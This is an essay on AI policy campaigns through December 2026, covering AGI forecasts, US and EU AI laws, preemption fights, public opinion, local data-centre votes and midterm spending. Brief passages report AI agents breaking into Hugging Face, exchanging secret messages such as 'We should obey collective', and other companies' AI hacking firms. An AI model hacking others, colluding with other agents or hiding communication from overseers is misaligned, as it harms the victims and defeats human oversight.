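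Anthropic's staff know things that the panel doesn't, and many of them gain if investors believe that powerful AI is near. The 91% also covers only those who responded. It's hard to say how much any of this matters, since the staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do.

### Four possible deadlines

A movement's deadline is the point after which a win would be too late. That point depends on what the movement wants, and it may not be any of these dates.

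For someone who fears that AI will escape human control, the deadline is the arrival of an AI capable of escaping. None of the forecasts in the table directly predicts when that will be. An AI might not need professional-level skill in every office job to escape, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were far below that level.

A limit on training may need to be in place sooner, before AI does most AI research. After that, progress could be too fast for any legislature to keep up with, and companies would have little need for the researchers whose resignations and open letters now influence them. Todd's and Kwa's dates for this point fall between 2027 and 2032. Superintelligence could follow within months if Cotra's extrapolation holds, or there could be many years of slower progress if experiments and judgement are bottlenecks.

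Dependence on AI would close off options more gradually. A government that uses AI to pay benefits and run its hospitals could still ban a dangerous model, but it would have to find a replacement first. The deadline for acting before an institution becomes this dependent will differ between a tax office and an army. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly institutions adopt AI, most won't reach that point for decades.

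Companies could also become too powerful to regulate before their models are especially dangerous. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's stock market debut in November valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. As pension funds buy such shares, more voters will have a stake in the industry's profits. But revenue is only a rough guide to political power, and the US government was still able to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks this summer. So companies were not yet too powerful to regulate at that point, though nobody has a good way of telling how soon they could be.

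These deadlines may fall at different times. Suppose AI does most AI research by 2030, but progress then slows, and schools and courts don't come to depend on AI until 2060. A campaign that wins in 2048 would be 18 years too late to limit that research but still have 12 years to influence how schools and courts use AI.

### Setting campaigns against the forecasts

A campaign that began in 2023 would end in 2028 if it took 5 years, in 2048 if it took 25 years (Bridgespan's average for a US policy victory), and in 2068 if it took 45 years (Bridgespan's figure for larger social changes). The table's third and fourth columns compare those dates with a single arrival year for advanced AI. The last two columns use forecasters' whole range of arrival dates and give the chance that the campaign finishes before advanced AI arrives.

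| Length | Ends | If AI arrives in 2030 | If AI arrives in 2050 | Before AGI, on the expert panel's forecast | Before AI fully automates coding, on one AI Futures forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2028 | 2 years to spare | 22 years to spare | Over 95% | At least 40% |
| 25 years | 2048 | 18 years late | 2 years to spare | About 64% | At most 20% |
| 45 years | 2068 | 38 years late | 18 years late | Just under 40% | At most 20% |

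The panel's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, they put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about a 45% chance that it arrives before 2048, when a 25-year campaign would end. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives a 36% chance that it arrives before the campaign ends and a 64% chance that it doesn't. This estimate is rough, because it combines medians from different people's answers. The last column comes from a member of Kokotajlo's team who gave a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

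Planning around the median date is misleading. A 25-year campaign would finish two years early if AI arrives in 2050, but a year late if it arrives in 2047, the superforecasters' median. Yet moving the median from 2050 to 2047 lowers the campaign's chance of finishing in time only from about 64% to 59%. Planning around 2050 overlooks a more than one in three chance that the campaign will be late, while planning around 2030 ignores the cases where a slow campaign would still work.

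Much of this spread comes from the experts' own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the panel's questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's doubt about their own answer. So even a campaigner who knew which expert to trust would have to plan for a wide range of dates.

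These percentages are for campaigns that eventually win, as every campaign in Bridgespan's studies did. The real chance of winning in time is lower in every row, but nobody has measured by how much.

The two forecasts differ most for campaigns that take around a decade. Under the panel's forecast, a campaign that matched Bridgespan's fastest US victory and ended in 2034 would have nearly a 90% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. Under the AI Futures forecast, it would have about a 20% chance of finishing before coding is automated.

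## How fast AI law has moved and what has lasted

No AI law so far has needed a decade to pass, and few campaigners can count on having that long. California's frontier AI law took effect 23 months after a state senator first proposed such a law, and Colorado enacted a broader AI law in five weeks. Keeping laws intact has been harder, and politicians have since revoked, postponed or rewritten most of the measures they adopted.

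| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Time taken | Takes effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | 37 months | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 | In force, with most duties on high-risk AI postponed |
| President Biden's executive order | – | October 2023 | – | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | 8 months | Never | Dead |
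| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | 5 weeks | Due February 2026, then June 2026 | Replaced May 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 months | January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | January 2027 | Amended March 2026 |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | June 2026 | 7 months | July 2026 | In force |

Nine months is quick for a legislature, but at the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of task an AI model can handle grows about fourfold in that time, and about fortyfold in the 23 months California took. Lawmakers can partly allow for this. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, and from 2027 California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year.

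### Europe's long law and its quick postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different things. Parliament and the EU's governments later added a chapter on these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026.

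The first bans took effect in February 2025. The rules for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, had problems before they took effect. Companies were meant to be able to comply by following technical standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and a second in August, and published the first standard only in October 2026. Meanwhile, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay.

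In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a law to postpone and simplify parts of the Act. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). National governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated these changes from a larger package and hurried them through because the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before that date.

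Most duties on stand-alone high-risk systems under the EU AI Act now start in December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties on AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028, a year later than planned and more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much and wanted deeper cuts, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concluded that they only gave the EU more time.

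This postponement did not change the chapter on general-purpose models, so people worried about frontier AI lost little. Developers have had duties under that chapter since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, its developer generally has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also make a company withdraw a model from the European market. This is the strongest power over frontier models in any law in the table, but it is only four months old, and its value depends on whether officials are willing to use it.

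The Omnibus also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth of nine prohibited practices. The Commission's proposal hadn't included the ban. Lawmakers added it after users of X's chatbot, Grok, made sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026, and it took effect in December 2026.

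### Fifteen months of Biden's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used a Cold War law on industrial production to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Neither issuing nor revoking the order required a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier.

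Some of the work continued after the order ended. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the Trump administration kept it, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials who dislike a policy can still keep the office that came with it and use its staff and expertise for their own purposes.

### What governors took out

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt by a US state to restrict frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The legislature passed it in August over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that the bill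 regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He asked a group of experts to propose a better approach.

Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, drew on the experts' report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents to the state and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models and caps fines at $1 million per violation.

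New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar bar on release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after lawmakers agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The March 2026 amendments removed the bar on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York's law also creates an office to oversee developers, which makes it slightly stronger than California's, but companies don't have to comply until January 2027.

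Colorado passed the most ambitious AI law but has kept the least of it. The 2024 law would have required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it while publicly expressing misgivings, and the legislature later delayed it by five months. In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

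### Fifty-one days against a ten-year ban

On 11 May 2025, Republicans on a House committee published their part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Putting the ban in this bill improved the ban's chances, because the bill could pass the Senate with a simple majority and few Republicans wanted to be responsible for defeating it.

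Within five days, 40 state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against the ban. Three days later, more than 100 organisations wrote to Congress. The House still passed the whole bill on 22 May, by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no.

On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all fifty states sent their own letter, and late in the month 17 Republican governors objected. Common Sense Media and other children's groups campaigned against the ban, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and musicians who feared it would undo Tennessee's law on AI copies of their voices. The AI safety field, through Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, was a small part of this coalition, which nobody had built for the purpose.

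Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main defender, first tied it to federal broadband money. On 29 June he agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying it didn't protect those groups. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, 51 days after its publication.

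The senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost, and Republicans could lose only three of their own votes on anything every Democrat opposed. A handful of wavering senators therefore decided the result, and the campaign worked because it reached them through people they already listened to, such as their own governors. Most of those people also had a reason to oppose the ban that was unrelated to frontier AI, since it would have taken power away from the states they governed.

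### Preemption keeps coming back

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republicans were "again shopping" for a way to stop states enforcing AI laws. They hoped to attach preemption language to the annual defence bill but gave up about two weeks later. Broadband Breakfast lists most of the attempts that followed.

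| Date | Attempt | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republican leaders try to use the defence bill | Abandoned in December 2025 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a task force to sue states and threatens some of their broadband money | In force, but it can't repeal a state law |
| 20 March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
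| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act would freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Overtaken by a narrower bill |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules override some state laws | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers in three areas | Not enacted; under revision |
| 19 November 2026 | Co-author of the FRONTIER Act proposes to let stronger state laws stand | A plan for the next Congress |

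Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which leaked in October, would also have preempted some state laws. None of these attempts has produced a statute, so the executive branch has had to rely on lawsuits and threats. Each time, EPIC has argued that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law.

Lawsuits can push a state to change its law even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state rewrote it before a judge ruled in either case. The suits weren't the only reason, since Colorado's governor had wanted changes from the beginning. But other states now know that an ambitious law may bring a federal lawsuit.

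Each version of Congress's plan to preempt state AI laws has been narrower than the last. The June 2026 draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its three-year freeze on state laws resembled the four-year one that cigarette companies won in 1965. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that AI companies would have faced audits twice a year in return, that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

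Seven weeks later the two took the rules for frontier models out of the larger draft and introduced them separately (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's requirements grow with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, states couldn't add "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, but could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI.

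Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January expires, and its sponsors have to start again. After Democrats won control of the next House in the midterm elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones alone. Companies would probably go to court over which state laws count as more protective.

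### An order cancelled overnight

In late May 2026 the White House invited the heads of AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on frontier models. It then cancelled the event after an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. One change cut the period in which the government could examine a model early from up to 90 days to up to 30.

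The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special care. Developers of those models may give the government access before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order binds federal agencies, but companies can decline to take part, and it expressly creates no power to require a licence. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme and finished almost on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that an official had said the scheme was ready but wouldn't describe what was in it.

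Lennett quotes two critics with opposite complaints. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the voluntary part a fiction that would let officials extend their control. Thierer's worry has some basis, since a company might hesitate to decline a request after the administration made Anthropic suspend two models that summer. But campaigners can't enforce a rule that depends on what officials might do next.

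On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, with national intelligence director Jay Clayton in charge. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job is to keep America ahead, but Trump didn't say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day.

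Groups outside the industry may get a hearing from Trump's AI "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Trump had already met the companies' leaders the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

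### Two international appeals

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The call isn't binding and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

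Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General can't force governments to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Governments signed the landmine treaty about fourteen months after Canada's invitation, so a year isn't an absurd target, but a framework for frontier AI would have to include the United States and China, which didn't join that treaty.

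### Rules are easiest to change before they start

Blocking a measure usually took days or weeks, while enacting one took months. Musk and his allies held up an executive order overnight, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month after it passed. Opponents of preemption took about two weeks to keep it out of the defence bill and 51 days to defeat the original ban. Every statute in the table except Colorado's took at least seven months.

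This advantage has gone to whichever side wanted to keep things as they were. Campaigners used it to protect state laws, and companies used it to fight limits on their models. Campaigners have had to use it repeatedly because each failed attempt to preempt state laws was followed by another.

Statutes have lasted better than executive orders, though some have been amended. Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature. The EU had to get a new law through Parliament and 27 governments to change some of the AI Act's dates, and that law left the Act's bans and its rules for frontier developers unchanged. These laws are all too new to show whether they will last for decades, as the settlement with the tobacco companies has.

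The changes tended to come after a law was adopted but before it took effect, as happened with Europe's high-risk duties, Colorado's law and New York's bar on release. At that point, companies hadn't yet spent money on complying, and nobody had benefited from the protections and would miss them. SB 53 took effect only three months after it was adopted, and it has survived.

One exception to this pattern is the AI Act's duty to train staff in using AI, which had applied since February 2025 when the Omnibus softened it. Companies now have to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it. SB 53 may also have lasted because it requires little, since demanding rules attract more opposition and lawmakers give companies longer to prepare for them. An early start date is still better for campaigners where the rule is simple enough to allow one. Europe's high-risk rules were not simple enough,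 because companies had no standards to follow.

### Mostly a duty to publish

No American law in force limits how powerful a model may be or how quickly companies may build the next one. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would do so, but Congress hasn't passed it. Biden's order required reports, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require publication and reports, and the FRONTIER Act would add audits. The two state bills that would have banned the release of dangerous models both passed their legislatures, but neither ban took effect.

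SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and California can fine a developer that breaks its own. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework and can revise it as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. If the framework allows the company to train a model that outsiders consider reckless, SB 53 gives the state no way to stop the training.

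Legislators have been willing to ban particular uses of AI. Europe's nine prohibitions are the main example. Congress took a smaller step with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Senators introduced it in June 2024, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025, eleven months after it was introduced. Congress passed no general AI law in that time.

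### Where the pressure came from

Public pressure probably contributed most to the bans on sexual deepfakes. Teenage victims campaigned for the Take It Down Act, and European lawmakers acted after a scandal that voters could understand without knowing anything about AI. Insiders also helped, including Melania Trump, who lobbied for the American bill. But no company wanted to defend sexual deepfakes, so a movement that faces a determined industry can't expect laws to pass as quickly.

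The defeat of the ten-year ban is the next best case. Several of the groups involved had large memberships, and Leicht thinks senators responded because the opposition looked real. But attorneys general and legislators organised first, and they already had offices, staff and a way to reach Congress. It's hard to say whether the parents and musicians alone would have persuaded the senators. In June 2026 House Democrats rejected the three-year freeze so quickly that a new public campaign could hardly have been the reason, though they may have learned from the earlier fights what their supporters would think.

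The evidence suggests that insiders had the most influence on the laws on frontier models. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor SB 1047, and polls showed that Californians supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. A panel of academics and support from Anthropic then helped SB 53 pass. Outsiders contributed less directly. Newsom convened the panel because he had vetoed SB 1047, so people who campaigned for that bill can fairly claim some credit for SB 53, the weaker law that replaced it.

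Transformer credits insiders with the AI Act's rules on testing and transparency. Biden's executive order followed months of meetings between officials and AI companies. It also followed the two open letters of 2023, which had put the risk of extinction from AI on front pages. Nobody can now separate the influence of the meetings from that of the letters, and the letters themselves came largely from researchers and executives.

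Public demand had even less to do with the reversals. European companies asked for the delay to the AI Act, and the missing standards gave officials a reason to agree. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, but few people voted for him for that reason. In New York, the governor negotiated the changes with legislators while technology companies lobbied her.

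## Whether public concern is turning into pressure fast enough

American opinion turned against AI before there was much of a movement opposing it. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | US adults asked | More concerned | More excited |
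|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 10% |

The share of Americans concerned about AI rose 14 points in about eight months, just after ChatGPT came out. It then stayed level for two years, while PauseAI and others were trying to raise it. Campaigning therefore explains little of how many Americans worry about AI, though it may still affect how much people care and what they do about it.

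Pew's question covers every kind of worry, so a parent who dislikes chatbots doing homework gives the same answer as someone who expects human extinction. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 US adults more specifically about superhuman AI, and 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and many of those people had probably never considered the question before the poll.

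### How much voters care

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The polls on AI's salience in autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

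Most of the gap comes from how the questions are asked. People who have to choose one issue usually choose the cost of living, but people who rate issues separately can call half a dozen of them major. All three results can be true if most voters care about AI but very few put it first.

The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't separate voters who were thinking about dangerous models from those thinking about their electricity bills. A Reason columnist thinks electricity prices were voters' main concern about data centres. The columnist also argues that 3% is a big rise, because nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024. That comparison is a guess, but a plausible one. If it's right, salience began to grow only after opinion had been stable for years.

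### From a statement to two bills

Ideas for stopping AI development reached Congress quickly. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call for a conditional ban on superintelligence, which replaced its earlier request for a six-month pause. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

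Five months later, on 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would stop construction of AI data centres across the country until national safeguards ensured that AI is safe, that workers share in its profits, and that it doesn't raise electricity prices or harm communities. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. The bill came three years after the institute's 2023 letter, which had asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't pause. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, cites that letter.

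On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary of the bill sets out a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models during development and after release. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

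The two campaigns for a ban define superintelligence differently. The institute's statement is about AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold: they would ban AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If it does, the bill might ban a product already on sale. Sanders and Casar might accept that, but many people who want a ban on a future danger would not.

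The Sanders and Casar bill came only ten and a half months after the institute's statement, but it's less clear that the statement led to the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, bases the case for the bill on recent accidents and on AI companies' own promises to stop if their models became unsafe, and doesn't mention the statement.

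Congress has not passed either bill, and both will expire in early January unless it does. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban and said it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

### Why attention surged in September

The accidents involved the AI companies' own systems. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which became public in July. They exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, including one that read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. By early September, Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their AI had hacked other companies.

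People had known about the Hugging Face break-in for weeks before tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign. The other companies' admissions, Astra and the proposed ban came in between, and that month an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly and Amodei called for a slower pace. Nobody has measured how much each of these mattered. The order of events suggests that one frightening accident wasn't enough, and that people paid more attention once those who build AI said how worried they were. Campaigners supplied little of this news, but they had a campaign that people alarmed by it could join.

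### Towns against data centres

The fastest-growing campaign that touches AI is the one against data centres, which began over land and electricity. In February 2026 the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of countryside for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November voters still overturned every rezoning by about 80%. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes the vote and tracks 43 other local measures on data centres.

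This opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion of US projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks it. By March 2026 more than 100 communities had passed moratoriums and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community.

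By Lundry's count, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on 3 November, and the side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46. Other trackers counted 41 measures and 40 wins. About 260,000 people voted on the measures, and 73% chose the restrictive side. That side did best, averaging 81%, when the ballot only asked for an opinion on having data centres nearby, and it got 78% on outright bans. It lost in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review of large industrial projects. The ballot there didn't mention data centres by name.

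Voters in these places make up well under 1% of the national electorate, and they had put the question on the ballot because many were already angry. Still, opposition is widespread as well as strong. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted in these places. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also didn't want a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

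People gave many reasons, including electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, some called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and a few feared surveillance. When Buchanan's team explained that data centres keep Netflix and GPS running, participants said those seemed to work fine already. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same webinar that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

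AI safety campaigners could draw on the public concern Mamo describes, because they also worry about loss of control. But Mamo advises candidates and was describing a mood, and the people who collected signatures in Wilmington won a vote about only four pieces of land.

### Does stopping a building slow a model?

Frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power, so a shortage of data centres could slow their development. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that, the morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of planned US capacity expansion.

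Suppose a company plans to add the same amount of computing power every month in 2027, but moratoriums stop 45% of each month's addition. By the end of December, it has as much as it had planned to have in the second half of July, so it is about five months behind. That is a serious delay in an industry where Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it is longer than any delay PauseAI has won.

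The actual delay would probably be shorter, since companies can get around local bans. The Information, which published *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, has also reported that Nvidia plans to put data centres in old telephone buildings. Elon Musk said on election night that data centres in space were looking appealing. Some American towns still want the investment, as Mamo pointed out, and so do other countries. A company short of computing power could also keep training its next model and ration what it offers to customers. Companies don't need planning permission to improve their training methods, although researchers do need computing power to test them. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts expect AI capital spending to remain robust in 2027.

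People's motives for objecting also matter, because a company can address most of their objections by building its own power station and paying its neighbours' water bills, and still train the same model. A movement that depends on anger about bills could then lose its supporters. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to prevent this by making safe AI a condition for lifting their moratorium. No local measure in Lundry's account does anything similar.

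The data-centre campaign has so far affected politics more than it has affected frontier AI models. It gave thousands of people practice at organising, as environmental protests did in southern Germany before the railway campaign. It also persuaded candidates that siding with the AI industry could lose them votes.

### What the money bought

The November midterms were the first general election in which AI groups spent heavily. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Of that, pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

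| Spenders | Money from | Method | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | Back candidates in both parties who favour the industry | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Mainly Anthropic and its staff | Back candidates in both parties who want safety rules | Democrats won, Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Attack candidates close to the industry | Every target lost |

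Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, so these results are weaker evidence of a defeat for the industry than they look. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, put the Democrats at 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. The clearest evidence that party mattered more than AI is that Public First supported candidates from both parties for the same reason, and only its Democrats did well. In Florida's 25th district, the Republican it supported lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

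The attack groups' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Their eleven targets include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups went after him, so ten people lost. Nine were Republicans, whose defeats could be explained by a swing to the Democrats. That doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future's largest bet was on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the industry's money, calling her "Data Center Darline" and saying she cared more about the president's data centre than about her constituents' living costs.

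Money on the safety side could backfire as well. In June, rival AI groups spent $27 million on a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Pro-safety groups supported Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had received little support from either side and promised not to take cues from "either of you", as Fortune (2026) reported. However, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier AI bills, will enter Congress in January.

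### Did AI move votes?

Analysts disagree about whether AI mattered in the 2026 midterms, partly because they mean different things by "mattered". Hashim thinks that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Lundry calls it an election about affordability, in which data centres were the part voters could see. But Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) both argue that anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

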